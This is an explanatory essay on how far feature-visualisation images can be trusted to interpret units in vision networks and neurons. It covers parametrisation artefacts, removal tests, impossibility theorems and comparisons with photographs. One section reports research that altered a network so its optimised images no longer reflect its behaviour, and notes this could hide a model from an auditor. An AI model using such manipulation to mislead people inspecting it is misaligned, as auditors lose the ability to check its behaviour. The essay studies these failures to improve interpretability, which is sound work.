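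Even then, the image leaves open whether the unit needs the parts together. A unit that simply adds up evidence for a snout, eyes and fur, each in its usual place, would also reach its highest activation with a complete head. The two kinds of unit differ in how they respond to incomplete heads, as these invented activations illustrate:

| Version of the optimised image | Unit that adds up the parts | Unit that needs them together |
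|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30 | 30 |
| Snout removed | 20 | 4 |
| Eyes removed | 20 | 6 |
| Snout alone | 10 | 1 |

"Dog head" describes the unit in the last column well, but would be too narrow for the other unit, which would respond moderately to any snout in the right place.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a more extreme case. A classifier's "grocery store" unit has to respond to both rows of produce and storefronts. Visibly different kinds of image that activate the same unit are called its facets. Earlier methods ignored facets and produced images that mixed their colours, scales and parts of objects. Everything in such an image may raise the activation, but the unit can activate without the full mixture, which no real shop resembles.

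### Changes that do nothing for the unit

With raw pixels and plain gradient ascent, the first step of the argument is almost literally true. Each pixel changes in proportion to its own effect on the activation, so a pixel with no effect keeps its starting value. Other parametrisations tie pixels together. In a linear one, where the image is a matrix A times the parameters, each step multiplies the pixel gradient by AAᵀ, so the change in one pixel also depends on the gradients of the pixels tied to it. Suppose an image has two pixels, and AAᵀ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. If only the first pixel affects the unit, the gradient is (1, 0) and the image moves along (1, 0.8), so the second pixel brightens almost as much as the first without increasing the activation.

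A change can even be harmful. Suppose brightening the second pixel lowers the activation, with a gradient of (1, −0.5). The image moves along (0.6, 0.3), so the second pixel still brightens. For a small step, the activation changes in proportion to 1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, so the step raises the activation overall even though the change to the second pixel lowers it. Further steps can correct this harmful change because the gradient keeps opposing it, but nothing corrects a change that doesn't affect the activation.

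In the Fourier parametrisation, every wave crosses the whole image, so strengthening one to improve an edge in one corner also adds stripes elsewhere, which vanish only if other waves cancel them. A coordinate network uses the same weights to compute every pixel, so changing them to improve one region can alter others. MACO has to include every wave at a fixed strength, whether or not the unit responds to it.

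The effect is easy to see when optimising an image for a single neuron, since many neurons receive input from only part of the image. In a Fourier run, anything that appears outside that part, and too far away for the random shifts to bring it inside, cannot have affected the neuron. Texture in this outer area therefore comes from the parametrisation itself, and similar texture inside the neuron's area may also come from the parametrisation.

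Image generators make pixels depend on each other much more strongly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe a method that adjusts a code of 4,096 numbers, from which a trained network generates the whole image. The images look far more natural because each change to the code alters many pixels in a coordinated way. But the generator learned that coordination from photographs, so if the birds in them usually sat on branches, a code that produces a bird may also produce a branch, even if the unit responds only to the bird.

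Optimising images through a generator brings back the ambiguity that optimisation was supposed to remove. Nguyen and colleagues observed that images made this way resembled the nine photographs that most activated each unit. In their paper on MACO, Fel and colleagues avoided generators because they considered it impossible to separate the generator's contribution from that of the network under study.

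### Content that the objective rewards for other reasons

Many methods do not maximise the activation alone. With a penalty R on unnatural images, each step becomes

Δx = ε₁ ∇ₓa − ε₂ ∇ₓR,

where ε₁ and ε₂ set the strength of the two pushes. Anything that lowers the penalty without changing the activation will now appear in the image. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, for example, spreads colour into areas that the unit ignores. Some methods blur the image before every step instead, which changes it without regard to the activation.

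Diversity terms can add whole objects. The one in *Feature Visualization* describes each image by a table G, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same places. For a batch of images, the objective is then roughly

Σᵢ a(xᵢ) − λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(Gᵢ, Gⱼ),

where the cosine is high for images with similar tables and λ sets the strength of the term. Adding an eye to one image activates channels that are quiet in the others, so it can raise the score even if the unit under study ignores eyes. The article warns that stray eyes do appear for this reason.

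Diversity terms are still useful, as the article's example of unit 4a:143 shows. An ordinary optimised image contained two eyes and edges that curved downwards, which suggested the top of a dog's head. In a diverse batch, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. The researchers concluded that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. An image without eyes that still activates the unit strongly is good evidence that the unit doesn't need them, while an eye that appears under a diversity term is only weak evidence that the unit responds to eyes. Similarly, a strongly activating image without a snout or without eyes would count against interpreting unit 4b:409 as "dog head".

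The argument applies even less well to VITAL, the method that Görgün and colleagues compared with MACO, because VITAL matches the activation statistics of photographs instead of maximising the unit's activation. These can be the photographs that most activate the unit. If the unit responds to beaks and most of those photographs also show grass, the matching would reproduce the grass.

To prevent this, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit, obtained by tracing the unit's activation back through the network. In their example, which uses a unit that detects ears, an earlier channel was strongly active on the background of a photograph. They estimated that the background had almost no relevance, and the resulting image left out some irrelevant content. The images may well be easier to understand, but the argument that they show causes depends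 on the relevance estimates rather than on the ascent.

### Content that matters only a little, or no longer

Even if every change the optimiser made raised the activation at the time, the finished image may contain parts that barely affect it. An eye that adds 1% to the activation can look as vivid as a snout that adds 60%. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* used transparency to address this problem in single-neuron images.

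Part of an image can also lose its effect during optimisation. The gradient depends on the current image, so a patch of fur that activated the unit at step 100 may add nothing by step 2,000, when a complete face has appeared. The gradient at the patch is then close to zero, so the optimiser leaves the patch in place. The patch helped activate the unit earlier, but it doesn't explain the activation of the finished image.

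### Checks on the finished image

Transparency tends to remove both useless and barely useful content. If a diversity term rewards a stray eye, however, the eye may stay.

Fel and colleagues use a version that needs almost no extra computation. The gradient passes through the pixels on its way to the phases of the waves, so the software can save the pixel gradient at every step, average it over the run, and hide the areas where the average was small. The resulting map shows where the activation was sensitive during the run, but not whether the final pattern there raises the activation. VITAL makes a similar map from the gradients of its matching objective, so its map can highlight an area that mattered for resembling photographs.

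Repeating the run from different starting noise helps identify accidental features, since leftovers from the early steps will probably differ between runs, while content that consistently activates the unit should reappear. But agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues note that runs from different random images often end in similar results. The runs also share a parametrisation and a prior, so a generator that draws a branch under every bird will do so in every run.

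Changing the parametrisation tests for that. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys and used the firing rates to guide two searches at once, one with a generator that produces realistic objects and the other with a generator that produces mostly textures. The searches used an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradient ascent because it isn't possible to backpropagate through a living brain.

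At one recording site, the first search ended with a bird-like creature on grass and the second with a brown curved surface. Both images produced about the same firing rate. They shared a curved edge, which formed the creature's neck in the first image. A researcher who used only the first generator might have concluded that the site responds to birds.

Across all sites, images from the two generators shared some content, but not much. Wang and Ponce estimated which image regions best predicted the firing and compared the maps from the two generators. The median correlation was 0.13 for maps from the same site and 0.004 for maps from different sites. Images optimised for the same unit of an artificial network were also more alike than images for different units. A second parametrisation can therefore expose content that came from the first, but the content they share may be hard to see. Two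 generators trained on similar photographs could also share a bias.

Another option is to drop the priors. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* did this with models that predict human brain responses, because images made with priors may not be faithful to the model. This removes the content that the priors add, but the images are harder to recognise, so it is harder to say what has appeared in them.

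### Removing one element at a time

The most direct check on whether an element raises the activation is to remove it and measure the drop,

D = a(x) − a(x without the element).

A useless element gives a D near zero whether it came from the parametrisation, a generator, a diversity term or an early stage of the run. A barely useful one gives a small D. For unit 4b:409, removing the snout, the eyes and the fur in turn would also help distinguish the two kinds of unit in the table above.

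Ding and colleagues ran removal tests on their mouse neurons, whose optimised images often had a fixed part and a part where the texture could vary. Masking the fixed part of the best image left 74% of the response, and masking the textured part left 33%. Both parts therefore contributed, but the textured part contributed much more, a difference that was not visible in the images.

The result of a removal test depends on what fills the gap. When Ding and colleagues replaced the fixed part with random pieces of photographs, the response fell to 55%, further than when they had masked it, perhaps because the unsuitable content suppressed the neurons. The comparison is only rough, because the replacement tests used the varied images rather than the single best one. Replacing the texture with textures optimised for other neurons left 74% of the response, so part of the response did not depend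 on having the right texture. A researcher who tries only one kind of filling could easily misjudge how much an element matters.

Removal can also miss an element that has a substitute. If either of two eyes is enough, the effect appears only when the researcher removes both. Researchers therefore also need to test removing elements in pairs and larger groups.

*Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity* uses a two-stage method to separate the main pattern from its context for units in convolutional networks. The method first optimises the centre of the image for the strongest response, then keeps the centre fixed and optimises the surroundings to raise or lower that response. The surroundings that suppressed the units most looked much like the centre. A pattern can therefore activate a unit in one place and suppress it in another, so a removal test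 supports a claim about an element only in the position tested. Ordinary gradient ascent would not reveal the suppression, because it avoids whatever lowers the activation.

### From the optimised image to photographs

If an element passes all these tests, the researcher knows that the pattern can drive the unit. To show that the pattern is also why the unit activates on photographs, the researcher has to find it in the photographs that activate the unit and show that removing it lowers the activation.

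In an invented example, a unit reaches an activation of 40 for pattern P, which occurs in one photograph in a million, and 12 for pattern Q, which occurs in one in a thousand. Gradient ascent will probably find P, and every removal test on the optimised image will confirm that P drives the unit. But P contributes only 0.00004 to the unit's average activation on photographs, while Q contributes 0.012, which is 300 times as much. The optimised image therefore shows what the unit can respond to but gives almost no information about what it usually responds to.

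Unit 4a:143 is a milder, real example. Its ordinary optimised image had eyes, but one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The eyes can't explain the unit's response to the spoon, whatever they contributed to the optimised image.

The same question applies to the comb-like lines in images for curve detectors. Cammarata and colleagues suggested that the lines may help the units to detect fur, or increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings. They also described how the lines could be a side effect. Edge detectors in the second layer respond less when there are lines at right angles to the edge, and this might help a curve detector exclude curves that are part of a repeating texture. If so, the lines can raise the activation without being what the unit is for. In photographs of wheels, painting out the spokes but leaving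 the rim would show how much the spokes contribute to the activation.

Results from noise may also not apply to photographs, because the gradient changes with the image. A run that starts from noise follows only one path, which may never come near a photograph. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* found that the small change that most increased a retinal cell's response varied systematically with the starting picture. The study concluded that no single most exciting image could summarise what such a cell does. Units deep in a vision model combine many more nonlinear steps than cells in the eye, so there is little reason to expect them to be simpler.

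Proponents of the causal argument did not rely on optimised images alone. Cammarata and colleagues wrote that there is no substitute for looking at the unit's response to real images. Zimmermann and colleagues questioned the causal argument because the priors may affect how faithfully an image shows the cause. They tested people's causal understanding by covering parts of photographs. It is also an empirical question whether a network processes optimised images and photographs in the same way.

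Olah's talk reports an experiment on a related unit, a detector for heads and necks facing right. Deleting it made the network misclassify animals that faced right. The network therefore uses that unit on photographs, but the deletion doesn't show which part of the animal activates it. For 4b:409, a researcher could cover the snout, the eyes or an equal area of fur in photographs of dogs and measure how much the unit's activation falls each time. If covering the snout removed nearly all the activation and covering the eyes changed nothing, "snout detector" would better describe the unit's response to photographs, even though its optimised image shows a whole head.

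## What a maximum says about a unit's other responses

Even if every element of an optimised image drives the unit, the image gives only one point of the unit's response, while an interpretation is a claim about how the unit responds to images in general. Knowing where a function is highest reveals almost nothing about its other values unless one also knows what kind of function it is.

### Two units with the same optimised image

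Let x be the strength of a pattern in an image, from 0 for plain grey to 1 for the finished optimised image. Two invented units respond to it as follows:

late(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

early(x) = min(1, 2x).

| Strength of the pattern | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of the late unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activation of the early unit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so a perfect search could return the same images for both units, with the same activations. But the units respond differently at every pattern strength in between. At half strength, for example, the late unit is inactive while the early unit is already at its maximum. Both functions are simple enough for a network to compute each with a single ReLU.

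The flat stretches aren't essential. The functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ each have one lowest and one highest point, and at x = 0.5 their values are 0.001 and 0.999.

### What the extremes can guarantee

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a theory on pairs like this. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image of d numbers, each between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. A feature visualisation then consists of four items:

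Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max).

The definition covers the images that produce a unit's lowest and highest activations, and the values of those two activations. This is more information than the method usually provides, because a real search may miss the true extremes and researchers often look only at the highest.

Geirhos and colleagues use the term "decoder" for any rule that turns the visualisation into predictions. A decoder takes the four items and predicts the unit's activation for every possible image. It could be a computer program or a person's judgement. Its error is the largest gap between the predicted and real activation on any image.

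Proposition 1 describes a decoder that uses neither image and always predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2. The real activation lies between the extremes, so the error is never more than half the range. If a unit's activation runs from 0 to 40, this decoder always predicts 20 and is never off by more than 20.

By Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee anything better, even if the researcher knows that the function is a neural network. For every unit f and every decoder, there is a unit f′ with the same visualisation for which the error is at least half the range. The proof stretches the late and early functions to fit the extremes of f. A decoder receives the same four items for both, so it has to make the same prediction p for the half-strength image. The real activations are 0 and 1, and

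1 = |early − late| ≤ |early − p| + |p − late|,

so at least one of the two errors on the right is 1/2 or more.

Theorem 2 also rules out a guarantee of predicting even whether an image's activation will be closer to the maximum or to the minimum, except for units that always give the same activation. The half-strength image is at the maximum for the early unit and at the minimum for the late one, but the decoder gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

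Geirhos and colleagues worked through increasingly strong assumptions about the function:

| What the researcher knows about the function | Can a decoder guarantee an accurate prediction? | Can it guarantee to tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that fits some dataset as well as possible | No | No |
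| It never changes faster than a known rate L (Lipschitz) | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of linear pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| Brightening a pixel always pushes it the same way, if at all (monotonic) | No | No |
| Its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points (convex) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No |
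| It is affine and has only one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The row for several inputs is the most surprising, because a weighted sum is about as simple as a function of an image can be. Take an image with a left pixel L and a right pixel R, and two units with the activations

0.99L + 0.01(1 − R) and 0.01L + 0.99(1 − R).

Both units are most active when the left pixel is white and the right one is black, and least active when the colours are reversed. But on an all-white image, their activations are 0.99 and 0.01. The optimised image contains both pixels at full strength and doesn't show which one matters.

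A simple remedy in this case is to limit the total distance the search may move the pixels from grey. The best images for the two units then differ, because nearly all of the change goes to the pixel with the larger weight. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty on the image could make affine functions predictable in this way. So a prior can make an optimised image more informative as well as more natural, at least for very simple units.

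A lower rate limit L allows fewer functions. If the activation has to rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, L = 1 allows only a straight line, but L = 2 allows both the late and early functions. Real units are unlikely to have an L low enough to nearly determine the responses in between, since changes a person could barely see moved the curve detectors' activations by several standard deviations.

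A decoder still does badly when judged by its average error across images instead of its error on the worst one. The average gap between x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ is 9/11, or about 0.82, so any single prediction has an average error of at least 0.41 for one of them. That is hardly better than always answering 0.5.

### Are trained units better behaved?

These worst-case results prove that a misleading unit with the same visualisation exists, but not that training ever produces one. Even the table's row for networks that fit a dataset leaves this open, because the proof uses a dataset whose labels, unlike ImageNet's, are chosen to make the misleading function the best possible fit.

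Geirhos and colleagues discuss this reply and leave it open. In their favour, the counterexamples are very simple functions and belong to large families of similar ones, so there is no obvious reason why training would avoid them. But Geirhos and colleagues accept that the training data could make such functions more or less likely. Theory can't yet settle the question, because nobody has a detailed account of which functions training produces.

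They also see no contradiction with experiments in which people predicted activations better than chance. People's expectations may happen to match how the units in those experiments respond, but there is no known way to tell in advance whether they will match a new unit's responses.

The reply therefore needs measurements on trained units. A researcher could choose units at random rather than for their attractive visualisations, write down what each visualisation predicts, and check the predictions on images that weren't used in the interpretation. This test works whatever function the unit computes. If 300 randomly drawn photographs produce no wrong predictions, the error rate on such photographs is probably below 1%, since a 1% error rate would give no errors only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

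Many units are inactive on most photographs, so somebody who always predicts "inactive" will usually be right unless the test draws equal numbers of photographs from each level of activation. The test also has to cover moderate activations, because adding the few photographs that activate the unit most would hardly help. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their top five or ten points and still differ near those points.

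The curve detectors are encouraging, since their activations fall gradually as images become less like the optimised one. However, researchers chose them partly because they were easy to study, so they can't establish how common this behaviour is.

Geirhos and colleagues offer a little evidence that units differ in this respect. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they ran 512 steps of gradient ascent from each unit's top 20 photographs and measured the angle between successive gradients. An affine function has the same gradient everywhere, so this angle would be zero. Units with smaller angles over the first few steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36, but the correlation weakened when later steps were included. How far the path deviated from a straight line had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). One correlation of −0.36 is not very convincing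 when there were several measures and hundreds of possible path lengths to choose from, and the team calls the evidence very preliminary.

All of this concerns networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that people can alter a network so that its visualisations no longer match its behaviour on photographs.

### Facets and the diversity term

If a unit has several facets, its response can have a separate peak for each, and a run of gradient ascent climbs only one of them. A single optimised image then correctly shows one facet of the unit but leaves out the others.

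Researchers have tried several ways to find a unit's other responses. One method, described in *Feature Visualization*, records a layer's activations over the whole training set, clusters them and optimises an image for each cluster centre. Another starts the optimisation from varied photographs. *Feature Visualization* itself adds a diversity term to the objective.

The table G that describes each image in the diversity term is a Gram matrix, a tool from style transfer. The software computes it from the activations h of one layer:

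Gᵢⱼ = Σ hᵢ(u, v) · hⱼ(u, v), summed over all positions (u, v).

The diversity term C is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the images' matrices, counting each pair of images twice.

Suppose a layer has one channel for fur and one for eyes. An image with fur at three positions, each with an activation of 2, gives the matrix a fur–fur entry of 3 × 2² = 12 and zeros elsewhere. Moving the fur leaves the matrix unchanged. If the eye channel also reaches 2 at one of the three positions, the entries become 12, 4, 4 and 4, and the similarity to the original image falls from 1 to 0.87. The term therefore rewards new textures and parts but not new positions. It could fail to separate two facets that consist of the same parts in different arrangements, unless some channel in the layer responds differently to the arrangements.

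For unit 4a:97, the batch of images showed four different curvy patterns. For unit 4a:143, the batch changed the interpretation from the top of a dog's head to the texture of fur. The unit would respond to a dog's head under either interpretation, but it would respond to a dog's flank only under the second, and the single image could not show whether it does.

Unit 5a:9 responds to many kinds of ball. The batch of images showed this, but did not neatly separate soccer balls into one image and golf or tennis balls into another. Clustering photographs can divide the kinds more naturally, but may be less useful for predicting how the network behaves on different data.

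The batch for unit 4e:55 contains cats, foxes and cars, which, unlike balls, have nothing obvious in common. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. No simple description covers all its facets, and an interpretation based on any one of them would miss the others. But people decide what counts as unrelated, so the line between a polysemantic unit and one with a broad interpretation isn't always sharp.

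### Why a failed search for a second facet proves little

A search can miss a second facet in several ways.

The simplest reason that repeated runs can miss a facet is bad luck with the starting points. If 5% of random starting images lead to a second facet, ten independent runs will miss it 60% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes 59 runs.

A diversity term helps show a unit's other facets, but not if they are much weaker than the main one. Suppose the software maximises the total activation of four images plus λ times C. Each image appears in six of the terms in C, so switching one image to a new facet can improve the score by at most 6λ. With λ = 2, that is 12. If the main facet reaches an activation of 40 and the other only 25, switching lowers the total activation by 15, so the highest-scoring batch shows the main facet in all four images. A larger λ would bring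 in the weaker facet, but it would also increase the score gained by adding objects unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes.

The other optimisation settings also affect the image. Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimised images for feature 14 of a sparse autoencoder for Stable Diffusion, and at first obtained a muddy texture that looked like a crowd. When they required the image to withstand stronger random shifts, rotations and rescaling, a structure like a bundle of cables appeared. The feature's dataset examples contained similar structures. Either image alone could have been mistaken for a full account of the feature, and without the dataset examples they would have had little reason to prefer the cables to the crowd.

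A facet may also lie outside what the parametrisation can produce. Researchers can guard against some of these failures by changing the parametrisation, the layer used for the Gram matrix and the strength of the diversity term, but the searches may still all miss the same facet. Photographs don't depend on the search, so a collection with plenty of cars would reveal the car facet of 4e:55 even if every optimised image showed a cat.

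### How far sparse autoencoders help

Sparse autoencoders should reduce the problem by splitting a polysemantic unit into features with one meaning each. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested this on one layer of the image generator. The generator turns noise into a picture over many steps, and a feature may play different roles at different steps. For each feature, they therefore chose up to three steps at which it was most often among the most active, and optimised separate images for each step.

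Most raw channels gave images without a clear meaning. Channel 1214 produced butterfly-like shapes at one step and noise at the other two. The autoencoder features gave images that were easier to interpret. Feature 9984 gave diagonal strokes, and feature 10331 gave human figures at two of its three steps. The dataset examples for feature 10331 also showed people. Other features gave roses, waterfall foam and a view receding into the distance.

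All the runs behind these results started from pictures that the generator had made with the feature amplified, so the runs may agree because of their starting pictures. This seems unlikely for feature 9984, because its starting pictures had no consistent diagonal structure. But starting every run with the same feature amplified may still steer the runs towards one facet, and the objective had no diversity term to push them apart. The study therefore gives better evidence that the features have a recognisable facet than that they have only one. Szokalski and Modrzejewski caution that the features may have several.

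The contrast with raw channels may also be less sharp than it looks. The team took the jumble of animal parts from channel 25 as a sign that the channel was polysemantic, but its dataset examples were all animals, including dogs, cats and bears. The label "parts of animals" would cover both the jumble and the examples, and it is no broader than "balls". The comparison covers two raw channels in detail. The team tuned its settings by looking at the images for the first 30 channels and 30 features, and ended up with different penalties for the raw channels and the features.

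Using an autoencoder also doesn't remove the gap between a unit's maximum activation and its ordinary behaviour. The best image for feature 9984 reached an activation of 10.6, while the highest in normal operation was between 3 and 4. Channel 25 reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5. Of the three steps, feature 10331 reached its strongest activation at the one where it was active least often. In all these cases, the optimised image comes from a part of the unit's response that the generator seldom or never uses. A sparse autoencoder feature is also the output of a neural network, so the theorems apply to it as they do to a neuron.

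### What suppresses a unit

The visualisation in the theorems includes the images with the highest and lowest activation, but most published work on vision models shows only the highest. Recent recordings from macaque monkeys suggest that omitting the lowest can leave out half of what a unit responds to.

In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded 453 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 394 in V4, a middle stage. They trained networks to predict each neuron's response to photographs, then used gradient steps to find the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses. They also searched 1.2 million photographs for both extremes. All images had the same overall contrast, so a blank picture could not be selected as the least activating one.

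Many neurons fired at a moderate rate even when the monkey saw a plain grey screen, so their responses had room to fall. For these neurons, the least activating images were as coherent as the most activating ones. A V4 neuron might respond strongly to one arrangement of contours and be suppressed by another. By contrast, when the team simulated a standard type of V1 cell that tolerates small shifts of its preferred stripes, the photographs that activated it least had nothing in common.

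Next, the team tested how much the two extremes reveal about other images, which makes the experiment a practical version of the decoder problem. They gave each of about 200,000 computer-generated images two scores, its similarity to the neuron's most activating image and its similarity to the least activating one. The scores came from DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of similarity. They then fitted the predicted response r as

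r(x) ≈ α · sim(x, most activating) + β · sim(x, least activating) + γ.

For V4 neurons with graded responses, this formula explained 23% of the variance on average. When random images replaced the most and least activating images, it explained 4%. Replacing only the least activating image also made the predictions significantly worse. For neurons that responded strongly to a few images and barely to the rest, the formula explained 13%, and the least activating image contributed almost nothing.

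So the extremes of these neurons' responses carry information about their other responses, unlike in the worst case in the theorems. But even with both extremes, this simple decoder left more than three quarters of the variance unexplained. A better similarity measure or a curved fit might explain more. The responses were also predicted by networks rather than recorded from the neurons, although the images that the networks ranked lowest did reduce the recorded firing of graded neurons below its usual level.

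The V4 results cover only the 205 neurons that the networks predicted well. A peer reviewer of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* argued that leaving out about half the neurons cast doubt on the results, and noted that earlier research had already found suppression by particular images. Images with equal overall contrast can also differ in effective contrast for a neuron, so some of the suppression may have a simpler cause.

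Independent recordings address part of this concern. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) used predictive networks to choose ten preferred and ten anti-preferred photographs for each V4 neuron from a set of 500,000, then showed them to the monkey in a later session. Typical responses to the preferred photographs were higher than responses to 98.5% of randomly chosen photographs, compared with only 5.5% for the anti-preferred ones, whose typical responses also fell below the response to a blank screen. Knowing what suppressed a neuron gave little information about what it preferred, so a researcher has to look for both.

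How far this applies to artificial units depends on how their responses are distributed. Gondur and colleagues measured skewness, which is near 0 if responses spread evenly around the mean and large if a few images produce exceptionally strong ones. The median was 0.87 for their V4 neurons. For units of ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, it was 0.99 in an early layer, 2.06 in a middle layer and 4.43 in a late one. Seeing anti-preferred images helped human participants predict the responses of the V4 neurons but not those of the network's units.

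One reason for the difference is that a ReLU turns every negative total into zero. Thousands of images then tie for the lowest activation, and whichever one the search returns is uninformative. Suppression still matters because it can cancel a trigger. In a hypothetical unit, fur adds 30 to the total and parallel bars subtract 40. The optimised image shows fur, and a viewer wouldn't notice the lack of bars because nearly everything else is missing too. Someone who interprets the unit as a fur detector would be puzzled when it stays inactive for a dog in a cage.

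To find the bars, a researcher can minimise the unit's total before the ReLU, or start from a photograph of fur and search for the smallest change that reduces the unit's activation to zero. Gradient descent can minimise a direction's activation, v·h, directly because it has no cut-off at zero. The resulting image needs the same checks as any optimised image, including whether the suppressing pattern occurs in photographs and whether adding it to a photograph that activates the unit lowers the activation.

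## Whether networks process optimised images as they process photographs

A unit deep in a network adds up hundreds of inputs, so an optimised image and a photograph can activate it equally strongly in different ways. A photograph of a dog might activate the unit through a few strong inputs, such as detectors for snouts and eyes, while an optimised image might reach the same total through many weak inputs that photographs rarely activate together. The optimised image would then show one way to activate the unit, but not how photographs activate it.

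### A circuit with two routes

Geirhos and colleagues built an extreme example by adding a few units to InceptionV1. They wanted a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but has a doughnut as its optimised image. They combined the network's feather unit F and doughnut unit D with a small classifier E, which they trained to output 1 for photographs and 0 for optimised images. If k is a large constant, the result is in essence

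A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)).

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A follows F. During gradient ascent, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A follows D. The ascent therefore produces an image of a doughnut, even though doughnuts in photographs have no effect on A. Copies of the circuit gave every class unit the optimised image of a different class, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

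The circuit needs a reliable classifier, and E was easy to train. It has only six convolutional layers, and it correctly sorted 99.49% of test images, including unfinished optimised images from many stages of the ascent. Another manipulation needs no classifier, because optimised images usually produce much higher activations than photographs do. In one layer of ResNet50, it added filters that stay inactive until the activation exceeds anything that photographs produce. All 512 units in the layer then had almost the same optimised image, and the network's accuracy did not change.

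Someone could use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor who relies on optimised images. An ordinary network contains no circuit designed to deceive, but it could still process optimised images and photographs through different internal pathways.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

To find out, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that optimised images and photographs cause throughout an unaltered InceptionV1. They used units in the final layer, because researchers already know which class each of these units should detect. For a pair of images, they took all the activations in a layer, one for every channel at every position, and computed the Spearman correlation. This ranks the activations within each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. Each layer then has three average correlations:

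- r_same, between two photographs of the same class
- r_diff, between photographs of different classes
- r_opt, between a photograph and an optimised image for its class.

The similarity score for the layer is

(r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

The score is 1 if the optimised image for "cat" resembles a cat photograph as closely as another cat photograph does, and 0 if it resembles one no more closely than an aeroplane photograph does. If the hypothetical correlations with a cat photograph were 0.30 for another cat photograph, 0.20 for an aeroplane photograph and 0.22 for the optimised image, the score would be 0.2.

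Comparing every pair of photographs in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the team chose ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that differences in the early layers could be harmless, since an optimised image may have unusual colours or textures and still show the right object. But units in the middle layers respond to parts of objects, so an image that explains how the network recognises cats should activate those units much as a photograph of a cat does. They conclude that optimised images do not explain how the network processes photographs, and recommend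 using them to explore ideas rather than to confirm them.

The rise in similarity over the last third of the layers is only mildly reassuring. Gradient ascent directly raises the class score, so activations in the layers just below it must somewhat resemble those for a real member of the class. Different processing in the earlier layers can also produce similar activations in a late one.

### What the similarity check can miss

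The check covered final-layer units and one way of making images, the standard method from *Feature Visualization*. A curve detector in layer 3b has only a few layers below it, and its optimised image may well activate them as a curve in a photograph does. Görgün and colleagues provide some evidence from a second network, though again for class units. They mapped activations in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50 in two dimensions. Photographs of five dog breeds formed five clusters, but the Fourier images for all five breeds gathered at one point away from any photograph. Such maps distort distances, so this is a rough indication.

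A low score can also have a harmless cause. Photographs of lawn mowers also tend to show grass. If the unit responds only to the mower, the best optimised image would show a mower without grass, and the missing grass would lower its score. A photograph of a mower on a lawn would score about 1, but it cannot show whether the unit responds to the mower or the grass. Missing grass is unlikely to explain scores near 0 in the middle layers, because a recognisable mower alone should produce some similarity there.

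Geirhos and colleagues call passing the check necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. They compare the check to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but cannot establish that a patient is healthy.

*Feature Accentuation* applied a version of the check that used a different correlation to images that start from a photograph. Ordinary optimised images did badly again. The accentuated images passed. On average, they resembled photographs of the target class more closely than those photographs resembled one another, and the article calls them "supernatural".

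Suppose that a pattern common to the whole class accounts for a share v of the variance in each photograph's activations, and that the rest is particular to the photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of v, while an image that contains only the common pattern has a correlation of √v with each of them. If v is 0.25, the correlations are 0.25 and 0.5. An optimised image can therefore match real photographs more closely than they match each other by exaggerating what they share, whether that is the mower or the grass.

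The method's penalty on changes to an early layer also accounts for part of the similarity. With no penalty, the images became more like ordinary optimised images. With a very strong penalty, they matched photographs well in the early layers but less well in the later ones. A moderate penalty gave the best match to the target class.

*Feature Accentuation* warns that realistic images are not necessarily good explanations. For instance, the school-bus features added to the iguana photograph explained nothing about the original, even if the network processed the new image as it processes photographs.

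### Weak and strong priors

*Feature Visualization* places methods on a scale according to how strongly they favour natural-looking images. The table adds the main danger at each stage.

| Prior | What it favours | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Patterns that never occur in photographs |
| Penalties on fine detail, random transformations | Smooth patterns that survive small changes | Loss of real detail, while the image stays unlike a photograph |
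| A trained image model | Combinations of content that the model learned from photographs | Objects and backgrounds that come from the image model |
| Dataset examples only | Existing photographs | Everything that accompanies the cause in the world |

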